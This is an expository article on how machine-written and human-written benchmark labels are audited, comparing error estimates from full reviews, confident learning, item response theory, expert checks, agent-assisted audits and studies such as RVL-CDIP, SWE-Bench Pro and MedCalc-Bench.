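Suppose checkers approve 98.6% of claims. If they never reject a right claim but approve 30% of the wrong ones, the true accuracy is 0.686 / 0.7, or 98.0%. If they also reject 1% of right claims, the true accuracy is 99.4%, because wrong claims are so rare that most rejections are false alarms. That one-percentage-point change lowers the estimated error rate from 2.0% to 0.6%, so the correction is useful only to auditors who have measured the checkers' error rates well.

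### An automatic estimate against a full review

RVL-CDIP is a standard benchmark for sorting documents. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, each labelled with one of 16 types, such as letter, memo or invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a review of every page, which took seven student volunteers about two years. The project lead rechecked every page a student had marked "no" or "unsure", and a sample of those marked "yes".

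Larson and Leach had a verdict on every page, so they could test *confident learning*, a common way to estimate label errors without human checks. A model is trained on the existing labels, then predicts the type of each page it was not trained on. The method compares the model's probabilities with the labels to estimate how many labels are wrong and flag the pages most likely to be mislabeled.

The researchers tried the estimation method with eleven models on the 40,000 test pages and got error rates from 2.0% to 6.0%. The review found 4,317 wrong labels and 402 that remained uncertain, together 11.8% of the total. Without the uncertain labels, the rate is 10.8%, still well above the highest estimate.

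LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models, produced the lowest estimate, 2.0%. It flagged 2.2% of the pages, and 57.1% of those had a wrong or unsure label. Someone who saw only the flagged pages might therefore think the benchmark was much less reliable than the estimate suggests.

The flagged pages contained only 10.5% of the bad labels, and about 10.8% of the unflagged pages had a bad label. Correcting every flagged page would therefore barely have improved the benchmark. A random sample of 400 unflagged pages would have revealed this, since it would contain about 43 bad labels on average.

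Confident learning works when errors are rare and scattered, because the model then learns mostly from correct labels. But the errors in RVL-CDIP follow patterns that the model can learn. For example, some pages show only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, although the notice fits none of the 16 types. A model that has learned the mistake agrees with the wrong label, so the method has no basis for flagging it.

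The same thing can happen with any answer key whose errors follow a pattern, including captions from an oracle that tends to make the same kinds of errors. Klie and colleagues also caution against using automatic error detection to estimate an error rate, though it is a sensible way to find labels to correct.

Part of the gap may come from the standard the reviewers applied. RVL-CDIP was published without definitions of its 16 types, so Larson and Leach had to write them. For instance, they classed scanned cheques as budget documents because cheques were more common under that label than under "invoice". Every cheque labelled "invoice" then counted as an error. This decision was reasonable, but someone else could have made the opposite one, and no automatic method could have predicted which rule the reviewers would choose.

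The definition of an error also affects the rate for the full collection of 400,000 pages.

| Verdict | Share of pages |
|---|---|
| A different type is correct | 3.84% |
| None of the 16 types fits | 5.17% |
| The label fits, but so does another type | 1.49% |
| Unsure | 0.98% |

Larson and Leach's headline figure of 10.5% includes the first three rows. Counting only labels with a known better alternative would give 3.8%, and including the unsure cases would give 11.5%.

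Whichever total is used, error rates differ widely between document types. By the headline definition, 1.5% of résumés and 31.3% of letters have a faulty label. Most of the faulty letter labels were corrected to "memo". A model's score on letters is therefore much less trustworthy than its score on résumés. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* also argues that a single mislabel rate does not show how errors are distributed among classes. Its method directs checkers to large groups with uncertain results and still gives a valid interval.

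A random sample came much closer to the result of the full review than confident learning did. In earlier work, Larson and colleagues checked 1,000 training pages of each type. They found that 8.1% had a wrong label and another 1.7% had more than one valid label, for a total of 9.8%, compared with 10.45% in the full review of the training pages.

The shortfall of about 0.7 points is larger than the sampling error of 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline pages and notice patterns that a sample does not reveal. For example, press releases appear under both "news article" and "presentation". Even so, the sample of only 5% of the training pages came within a point of the full count, while the closest automatic estimate for the test pages was almost six points too low.

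## How far human and machine checkers can be trusted

TACRED's first checkers reported a far lower error rate than a later review of the whole dataset found, so human verdicts aren't always reliable. Researchers can measure how often checkers are right by hiding claims with known answers among the ones they check.

### Experts and claims with known answers

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts this way on AI-written research reports. The experts were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed questions on subjects they had published on, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. They judged about 40 claims from each report against the scientific literature. The test set covers 15 reports, so there were probably only five experts.

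Its 621 claims include 143 with known answers. The researchers made 120 of these by introducing an error into a real sentence, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The other 23 are narrow statements that their cited sources support. The experts knew that they had to pass a hidden test to get full pay.

The experts judged 87 of the 143 planted claims correctly (60.8%). The known answers seem sound, because the experts accepted 99.3% of them after the researchers revealed the test.

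The 60.8% is easy to misread because most of the planted claims were false, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts made 56 mistakes. Only 23 claims were true, so the experts must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false claims (28%). If they recognised all the true ones, they accepted 56 false claims (47%).

The experts would probably be more accurate on ordinary claims. Of the claims without a planted error, 27% were unsupported. With that mix, experts who recognised every true claim and missed 47% of the false ones would be right 87% of the time. But an audit is meant to find false claims, so the miss rate matters more than overall accuracy.

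### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues then had the same experts correct the labels in a procedure called *audit-then-score*. An AI agent checks each claim, and if its verdict differs from the current label, it must give evidence and reasons. An expert compares these with the reasons for the current label and changes the label if the agent has the better case. The researchers score the agent only after this step, against the corrected labels.

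They ran three such rounds, each with a stronger agent.

| Round | Agent whose verdicts the experts reviewed | Accuracy on planted claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon Science article by the same team, attributes the gain to the difference between the two tasks. An expert starting from scratch has to find the evidence and judge it, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two arguments.

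The first round supports this explanation. The agent alone was right on 104 planted claims (72.7%). After reading its arguments, the experts were right on 115, more than either had got right alone. The experts switched to the agent's answer on 32 of the 40 claims that only the agent had got right, and kept their own on 19 of the 23 that only they had got right.

Some of the improvement may come from the extra time experts spent on the claims, since no comparison group rechecked them without an agent. The three audit rounds took about a third of the experts' total time.

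The procedure can also favour the agents that take part in it. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival, but the experts had settled many of the labels after reading DeepFact-Eval's arguments. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to an agent's style of reasoning, and they plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. They also report that no rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the planted claims, whose answers don't depend on anyone's arguments, so its lead is probably real, though the size is uncertain.

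### Checking a number against a table

Checking a single claim in a research report can take hours, while checking the mean given in a caption takes seconds. The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a caption audit. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a value above it for a given year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the workers had to decide whether that value was correct. The values actually came from the researchers, who had planted errors that models often make.

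| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that the task's written rules exclude | 31% |

The caption that puts Van Buren's peak in the wrong month has the second kind of error, because the value is in the data but belongs to another date. If checkers miss 23% of wrong claims and never reject a right one, the true error rate for CaTS-Bench would be about 1.8%, compared with the reported 1.4%. If they miss 69%, it would be about 4.5%.

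Zhou and colleagues probably did better than this, since their sheets put the true value next to each claim. However, Beck and colleagues scored each worker on seven values, four of which were wrong, and people may well be less alert when only one claim in 70 is wrong.

Some workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values than other workers, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy barely changed. A small bonus for the most accurate workers had no clear effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

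### A label already on the screen

Everyone in that experiment saw the AI's value before answering, so the results can't show how much it influenced them. Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion on later judgment *anchoring*. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group that sees no suggestion.

In the main experiment of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's choices, either as a list or already highlighted on the form.

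| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. The second figure comes from the group that saw a plain list. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the people who made the answer key had seen its answers. In the answer key, one theme, basing decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19.

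The labels made with suggestions are not necessarily worse. Annotators with 20 themes to consider may overlook some, and a list of suggestions can remind them. Unaided annotators also agreed with one another only poorly to moderately, so their majority vote is an unreliable ground truth.

But the experiment does undermine agreement as evidence of quality. Five people who have all seen the same suggested label aren't independent checkers, and a high kappa between them may partly measure how persuasive the label was. The suggestions didn't save time either. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though those who saw suggestions had an extra question to answer. The annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their work.

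Other studies differ on whether suggestions harm accuracy. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students who received suggestions were more accurate and agreed with each other more often, but the paper warns that they could accept more of a model's errors as they come to trust it. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), people who corrected a program's analysis of sentence structure produced worse annotations than people who worked without it. In the small test for *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, hiding the model's labels made little difference.

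Anchoring isn't always the reason that labelling text beforehand and judging a system's output give different results. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) compares the two methods on entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the person or thing it refers to. Systems got vastly different scores under the two methods, possibly because a person judging an output can accept a valid answer that differs from the existing label.

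### Several reviewers and planted errors

The simplest protection against anchoring is to have checkers record their own judgment before they see the label. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* recommends a version of this in which people annotate independently and a reviewer then examines the results. Independent annotation takes longer than approving a model's answers, so auditors might reserve it for claims that involve interpretation, such as whether a series was "stable".

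Adding reviewers helps if each one catches most errors. If three people each independently catch 77% of a certain kind of error, a majority vote catches 87%. But if each catches only 31%, as with the rule-based errors in the emissions tables, a majority vote catches 23%, which is worse than a single reviewer.

When the three reviewers vote, a lone reviewer who notices an error is outvoted. If an adjudicator instead examines the evidence and decides on every claim that any reviewer rejects, the adjudicator sees 67% of these harder errors, but also more false alarms.

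These figures assume that the reviewers work independently. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that second reviewers often deferred to the first when their specialisms differed even slightly, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Reviewers also grew less attentive over long sessions.

Planted errors can show how well the whole checking process works. The auditors of a caption benchmark could alter 50 correct claims, for example by moving a peak to another month or calculating a percentage from the wrong starting value. If the checkers miss 10 of them, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 33%. The auditors could then adjust the benchmark's measured error rate to account for missed errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, however, because Beck and colleagues' workers would have looked very reliable in a test that used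 only wrong digits.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI combined several of these safeguards in July 2026 when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark with 731 public tasks from real software projects. A model has to add a feature to a program, and the benchmark runs hidden tests on the resulting code. These tests serve the same purpose as a reference answer and can be wrong in similar ways. Some require details that the instructions never mention, and others accept incomplete work.

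According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and earlier models' attempts. It flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often shows whether a programmer could reasonably infer an unstated requirement. After several independent runs, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final judgment.

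In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. OpenAI trained them on the types of fault and on borderline cases. They studied the instructions, tests and reference solution, and formed their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They then chose a type of fault and a severity, and sent disagreements and doubtful cases for further review.

| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 tasks |
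|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The engineers and the agents largely agreed that the flagged tasks had problems, but agreed less on what the problems were. The engineers' choices overlapped with 74% of the fault types that the agents identified. The two groups differed most on overly lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

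Because the engineers first judged the tasks independently, their verdicts are more convincing than if they had simply approved the agents' findings. But the filter had already flagged every task they saw, and OpenAI mentions no control group of unflagged tasks. Such a group would have shown how often engineers find fault with sound tasks and how many broken tasks the filter missed among the other 445, which neither percentage includes.

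A different auditor checked the full set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. That range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

Such tasks probably matter, because the best models now pass 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes, and the models could be getting others by remembering the original code.

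Human checking had already fallen short on an earlier version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 to fix faulty tasks in the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned that version in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It has now withdrawn that recommendation too.

### Finding bad labels from models' answers

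Using five engineers per task is too expensive for most benchmarks, so researchers have looked for ways to let models do more of the checking. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a method that needs only a record of which models matched the answer key on which items.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. In the version used here, the chance that a model of ability *θ* matches the key is

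*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The chance that a model's answer matches the key is close to *c* for a very weak model and close to *d* for a very strong one. If the key is right, strong models should nearly always match it, so *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, models match it less often as they get better. The researchers therefore fit the curve to each item twice, with *d* fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the item if the second curve fits better.

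They applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. It flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% were mislabelled. In one flagged item, the answer marked as better tells readers to expect women to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

The method can find bad labels, but it is less reliable at finding all of them. After the researchers removed items on which the models' answers carried no useful information, 18,290 unflagged items remained. If 3% of these are faulty, the method missed about 550 faulty items and flagged about 710, so it missed roughly two in five.

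The method needs a large group of models. With all 114, 98% of the top 100 items were mislabelled, but with only seven, the figure fell to 71%. Much simpler methods do nearly as well. When items were ranked by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, 79% of the top 874 were faulty.

Flagged items can also expose models that have learned a benchmark's mistakes. One reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged preference items, while comparable models agreed on 38%. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmark's labels or tuned it too closely to such tests.

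### An agent that inspects the whole task

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, checked benchmarks more directly with a system called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent collects a benchmark's files, and another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects each task for faults in the instructions, the software environment and the grading, which includes the reference answer. For each fault, the second agent has to name the file that contains the evidence, rate the severity and suggest a repair.

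The system found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The share with major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. A major fault can be an ambiguous question or missing software as well as a wrong label, so these figures are not label error rates.

People then reviewed 56 of the major findings, from 12 widely used benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the 73% figure runs from about 60% to 83%. If a similar share of the other findings is wrong, the system has counted some sound tasks as faulty.

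The system also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of how well agents use a computer's command line, had independently proposed repairs to some tasks. Wang and colleagues identified 21 separate faults in these repairs, of which their system had fully matched 14 and partly matched three. False alarms and missed faults bias the 25.7% in opposite directions, and the samples are too small to tell which effect is larger.

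The auditor's results depend heavily on how much evidence it reads. In its basic mode, which produced the 25.7%, it reads only the task's files. In a second mode, it also reads records of models attempting the task. Across several benchmarks, the basic mode rated as major only 53% of the major faults that the second mode found. Reviewers confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 findings from the second mode, all from SWE-bench Verified.

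The best argument for machine auditors is that they can examine every item, including those nobody suspects. They can run code, open dozens of files and apply the same instructions to the last task as to the first. A person can also quickly check a finding that comes with a file and a suggested repair. Even at 73% precision, checking a list of such findings is a far better use of a reviewer's time than searching through 34,285 tasks.

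### When checkers share the key's mistakes

A machine auditor is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers. This could happen often, since Kim and colleagues found that different models tend to share mistakes.

Item response theory can flag a correct answer as an error if strong models all choose the same plausible alternative. This may have happened with GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions written by experts. The method flagged six of its items, and the researchers assume that the answer key is right for all six.

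The opposite error is more serious for semi-synthetic captions. If an oracle calls a flat series "rising" and the strongest models make the same mistake, better models match the key more often, and the false label looks excellent. Disagreement among models is therefore a better check on keys produced by people or simple rules than on keys written by a similar model.

Shared mistakes can also distort the measured precision of such methods. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* relies on GPT-5.4 to decide which flagged items were really mislabelled, after reading other models' arguments for and against each answer key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models used to rank suspicious items hardly changed the ranking. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a bias that all the models share.

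People and models may be better at catching each other's mistakes. In the first audit round of *DeepFact*, the experts were wrong on 56 of the 143 planted claims and the agent on 39. Both were wrong on 16, close to the 15 or so we would expect if their errors were unrelated. This is a small sample of artificial errors, but it suggests that a person can catch mistakes that a second model might miss.

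The 16 shared errors also show a limit of adjudication. The experts corrected none of them in that round, because neither the expert nor the agent had a reason to recheck claims on which they agreed. Finding such errors requires checking a random sample of undisputed claims.

### When the audit itself is faulty

An audit depends on code as well as judgment, and the code can fail without anyone noticing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the faults in their own audit and grouped them into five types. They altered the questions in five safety benchmarks, rather than checking labels, and measured whether two small models' scores changed when they should and stayed the same otherwise.

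| Type of fault | Example from their audit |
|---|---|
| A change that has no effect | The program relabelled the answer options, but the scoring code built its own version of the question and ignored the new labels. |
| Answers that the program can't read | The program could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. |
| Scoring that doesn't follow the benchmark's rules | A score of 99% on a bias test looked like fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype. |
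| Wrong error bars | The program resampled original and altered questions separately, although they came in pairs. |
| A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark | The measure penalised a model for giving the same answer about different social groups, which is what a fair model should do. |

Li and colleagues introduced one fault while repairing another. Their new scoring code for ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise hateful text, looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the code fell back on the more common answer, and rewording the questions seemed to have exactly zero effect. The researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

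This was a small case study, and Li and colleagues don't claim that other kinds of audit fail in the same ways. But the first two faults have clear counterparts in a keyword check of captions. If the search misses the phrase "topped out at", claims that use it never reach a checker, and the audit reports no errors in them. If the program reads "12,480" as 12, a correct claim looks wrong.

Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of every fault they find in their own work, including how they found it, what the wrong result looked like, how they fixed it and how much the result changed. From such a log, readers might learn why the CaTS-Bench audit contains impossible percentages.

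## What audits have found in machine-written captions and labels

Researchers who check machine-written captions and labels report that from about 1% to more than a third are faulty. These percentages are hard to compare because some researchers checked finished answer keys, some checked raw captions, and some checked only claims that a model had already approved.

### What makers find in their own data

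*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a voice assistant can turn a spoken request into the right tool call, an instruction to a program such as a taxi-booking service. The benchmark has 6,134 requests in English and six Indian languages. Language models wrote many of the reference answers, each of which names a tool and fills in its settings. Two annotators checked 507 randomly chosen items and confirmed 496 (97.8%, with a 95% interval of 96.2% to 98.8%).

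Most of the other 11 answers had the wrong level of detail, such as "Chennai" where the request called for Velachery, a neighbourhood of that city. Jain and colleagues consider these differences minor, but whether they are depends on the scorer, a model that compares each assistant's answer with the reference. In one of their examples, the scorer rightly fails an assistant for giving the state of Maharashtra where the reference has the city of Mumbai. It could also fail an assistant that gives the correct answer, "Velachery", when the reference is "Chennai".

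The interval is also somewhat too narrow because the team translated its Indian-themed requests into the six other languages, so one bad answer can recur in several versions of the same item.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure, 97%, for the accuracy of human annotators. The benchmark tests whether models can spot false sentences in image captions. Ten models wrote the captions, and the annotators marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown. The researchers then rechecked 539 of these marks, from 100 randomly chosen images, and agreed with 97% of them. Marking a false sentence as incorrect counts as a correct mark, so the figure doesn't support the researchers' inference that the vast majority of the descriptions match their images.

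The captions themselves are less accurate. Excluding unknowns, 85.0% of 93,180 sentences were correct. The rate ranged from 73.4% for ShareGPT's captioner, released in 2023, to 93.5% for GPT-5, released in 2025. GPT-5 wrote about 4.5 sentences per image, so if its errors were independent, about 26% of its captions would contain at least one false sentence. For ShareGPT, with 8.8 sentences per image, the figure would be 93%. Both estimates are too high if errors cluster in difficult images.

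A 3% error rate in the human marks hardly matters for ShareGPT, whose sentences were wrong 26.6% of the time, but it matters more for GPT-5, at 6.5%, because a few missed errors would noticeably change that rate. Better captioners also make subtler mistakes. Given one true and one false sentence by ShareGPT, GPT-5-mini rated the true one higher about 82% of the time. For sentences by Gemini 3 Pro, it did so only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. If people have the same difficulty, audits of newer captions will miss a larger share of the errors.

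#### Claims that a model had already approved

In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model split detailed human captions into claims. A second model then decided whether a machine-written caption supported, contradicted or omitted each claim. Two volunteers, who were friends or acquaintances of the researchers, checked some of these verdicts against the images. They confirmed 142 of 150 "supported" claims (94.7%) and found that 139 of 150 "contradicted" sentences (92.7%) conflicted with the image. Agreement between the volunteers, measured by kappa, was 0.88 and 0.87 for the two checks.

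The 94.7% in the first result measures how far to trust the model's approval of a claim, not how much of the captions is true, because the volunteers saw only claims that the model had already passed. The model's verdicts on whole captions were much less favourable. It judged that 37% of the sentences in the first quarter of a caption contradicted the human reference, as did about 47% in the middle half. These figures are averages over six captioners, with extra weight for sentences about fine detail. Most of the six were small models, and the weighting favours the kind of sentence they most often get wrong, but checks by the second group of volunteers suggest that few of these contradictions were false alarms.

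Some sentences neither matched nor contradicted anything in the reference. The volunteers checked about 100 such sentences from each of two models, all taken from the ends of captions. They classed 88% of the first model's sentences as filler, such as remarks about a pleasant atmosphere, and 4% as false. For the second model, the figures were 81% and 5%. An audit that counted every unmatched sentence as an error would therefore greatly overstate the errors in these captions, since most of the sentences are uninformative rather than false.

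Saito and colleagues likewise found that a caption's first sentence, usually a general overview, was less likely to be false than the sentences just after it. An auditor who reads only the opening of each caption will probably underestimate the error rate.

#### The team's captions and other people's

*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes new captions for hundreds of millions of web images, written for training image generators, and compares them with three existing sets for the same images. Seven unpaid volunteers made 217 judgments on 137 claims without knowing which set a claim came from or any model's verdict on it.

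| Captions | Judgments | Supported | Uncertain | False | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 111 | 78.4% | 19.8% | 0% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 47 | 70.2% | 21.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| PixelProse | 39 | 59.0% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 2.6% |

The error rate of the team's own captions is about 20% if uncertain claims count as errors and 0% if they don't. The volunteers were particularly hesitant about lighting. They confirmed only 6 of 13 lighting judgments for the team's captions, compared with all 16 on camera angle and framing. The sample deliberately covered eight types of claim, including rare ones, so the percentages don't show how often an ordinary claim is right.

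The volunteers also judged claims from only the first 64 words of each caption. The team's captions average about 187 words, so roughly two-thirds of the text went unchecked.

The team's captions probably came out best because the team used a newer captioning model. The volunteers didn't know whose captions they were judging, so loyalty can't explain the result. The newer model made slightly fewer unsupported claims when given a plain request for a detailed caption than it did under the team's instructions (2.2% against 3.0% by one automated judge, 4.5% against 6.6% by another). The team's instructions led it to fit more claims into the same number of words.

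#### Images that failed the first check

The lowest pass rate, 26%, comes from *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether models can tell apart two pictures that differ in one respect, such as a dog on a couch and a doll on the same couch. A language model proposed the changes and image generators made the pictures. An automatic filter discarded 75% of the results, and five crowd workers judged each of the rest. To pass, a result needed at least four workers to agree that the picture looked natural, the caption made sense and the two matched.

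Most of the failures looked unnatural, which is a separate fault from a wrong caption. Three further checks, on whether the edits to picture and text were correct and minimal, had pass rates of 80%, 84% and 95%. If each rate covers only the items that reached that check, about one in six items passed all four.

None of these rates is the error rate of the published benchmark, which contains only the items that passed. A strict filter removes most bad items but not all. Suppose, for illustration, that each worker independently approves 90% of sound items and 30% of faulty ones. A first-round pass rate of 26% would then mean that about 74% of the items were faulty, and that about 9% of those that passed still were. A maker who filters a dataset therefore still needs to check a sample of what is left.

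Image generators have improved since. Saito and colleagues also checked sentences against images that models had generated from them. The sentences correctly described 34.1% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open model from 2024, and 91.0% of those from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, from 2025.

### An outside audit of MedCalc-Bench

Doctors use scores such as CURB-65, which estimates how dangerous a case of pneumonia is, to help decide who needs treatment or a hospital bed. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate 55 such values from a written description of a patient. To produce its labels, GPT-3.5 matched patients to questions, GPT-4 picked out the relevant facts, and ordinary code calculated the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited all 1,047 test items in the version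 most researchers had used.

Auditors found errors at every stage of the process. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, another blood protein, and recorded a value that no living patient could have. The code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, counted one component twice. Another item required a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's was low. That question has no correct numerical answer, and a model that declines to give a number is marked wrong.

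#### Two automatic passes

In the first pass, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each label against the facts and rules behind it, and could search the web. The researchers ran it five times per label and flagged the 279 labels (26.6%) in which at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. A physician on the team picked seven flagged cases from his specialty and agreed with the flag in all seven.

In the second pass, the researchers gave the same model only the patient's description and the question, and it calculated the answer afresh. It could search the web, run code or mark the question as unanswerable. The researchers again ran it five times and kept a new label only when the runs largely agreed, which happened for 887 items. On 220 of these, the new label differed from the original by more than 5%, and the model marked another 66 as unanswerable. These 286 items, out of 1,047, are the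 source of the headline figure of "at least 27%".

The two totals are close, which suggests that seeing the original label did not make the model much more lenient. But both passes used the same model, so if it misinterprets a rule, it could raise the same false alarm ten times.

#### Fifty cases for the physicians

Three physicians, all members of the research team, then calculated answers for 50 items on which the original and new labels differed most. Each physician worked on scores within their field and in most cases saw neither label. One physician handled each item.

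| Labels compared with the physicians' answers | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 50 (20%) | 11–33% |
| Recalculated by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 of 50 (74%) | 60–84% |

The 50 items are a targeted sample, so the 20% is not an estimate of MedCalc-Bench's overall accuracy. The comparison shows that when the two labels conflict badly, the new one is usually closer to a physician's answer, though it was still wrong in about a quarter of these cases.

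"At least 27%" is therefore not a firm minimum, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. If the original label were wrong in 80% of all 286 disputes, as it was in the physicians' sample, that would be about 229 errors, or 22% of the test set. This estimate leaves out any errors among the 160 items on which Gemini's runs disagreed, which Ye and colleagues reasonably suspect are harder and more error-prone, and any items on which both labels are wrong in the same way.

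The definition of an error also changed between the steps, so the 27% and the 20% measure slightly different kinds of mistake. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, and for those below 20 the researchers counted a label as agreeing with the physician if it was within one point. In the automatic comparison, a 3 in place of a 4 counted as an error. The stricter rule is right for judging an answer key, since the benchmark's scorer allows only a 5% difference and would reject a correct 3 if the key listed 4.

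#### Effects on scores and training

In February 2026, four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 items when graded against the original labels. Their scores were 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected labels. Some of that rise could come from mistakes that the tested models share with Gemini, which wrote most of the new labels.

Some of the original labels may have been right where the new ones were wrong. The two sets agree on 601 of the 887 items, or 67.8%, so a model that scored 69.4% against the originals must have matched the original label on at least 14 disputed items. Either the model repeated some of GPT-4's errors, or GPT-4's original labels were right and Gemini's new ones were wrong.

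Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of training on such labels. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and rewards make successful ones more likely. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Everything else was the same, including the 4,593 training questions.

Both copies began at 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the copy with the new labels averaged 51.9% and the other 38.4%. The reported interval for the 13.5-point gap is 10.6 to 16.6, which is narrow for a test of 50 questions. It seems to reflect how much the scores moved between snapshots of the two models. It doesn't measure how much the gap would change with 50 other patients or if someone repeated the training.

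The two sets of labels also differed most on these 50 cases, so the effect is largest here. Across the 887 items the gap was 8.7 points, though the new labels served as the answer key in that comparison. The gap was about one point on a general medical exam and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench.

The copy trained on the original labels still improved by ten points on the physicians' cases, although labels of that kind were right on only a fifth of those cases. Part of the gain may come from learning the required answer format. As with the audio questions that Rouditchenko and colleagues used, a model can learn something useful from a flawed answer key, but here training on a better one helped considerably more.

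### The rates side by side

The table also includes several audits from earlier sections. "Makers" includes people who worked for the team that built the dataset. The POPE figures give equal weight to "yes" and "no" questions.

| Audit | Material | Checkers | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | CaTS-Bench captions | Makers | 2,879 claims | 1.4% wrong |
| Jain and colleagues | Machine-written tool calls | Makers | 507 items | 2.2% faulty |
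| Saito and colleagues | Human labels for machine-written sentences | Makers | 539 labels | 3% wrong |
| Saito and colleagues | Captions by ten models | Makers | 93,180 sentences | 15.0% wrong |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Captions of web videos | Makers | 134 picture and 134 sound captions | 20.9% with an error |
| Hu and colleagues | Claims that a model had approved | Makers' acquaintances | 150 claims | 5.3% unconfirmed |
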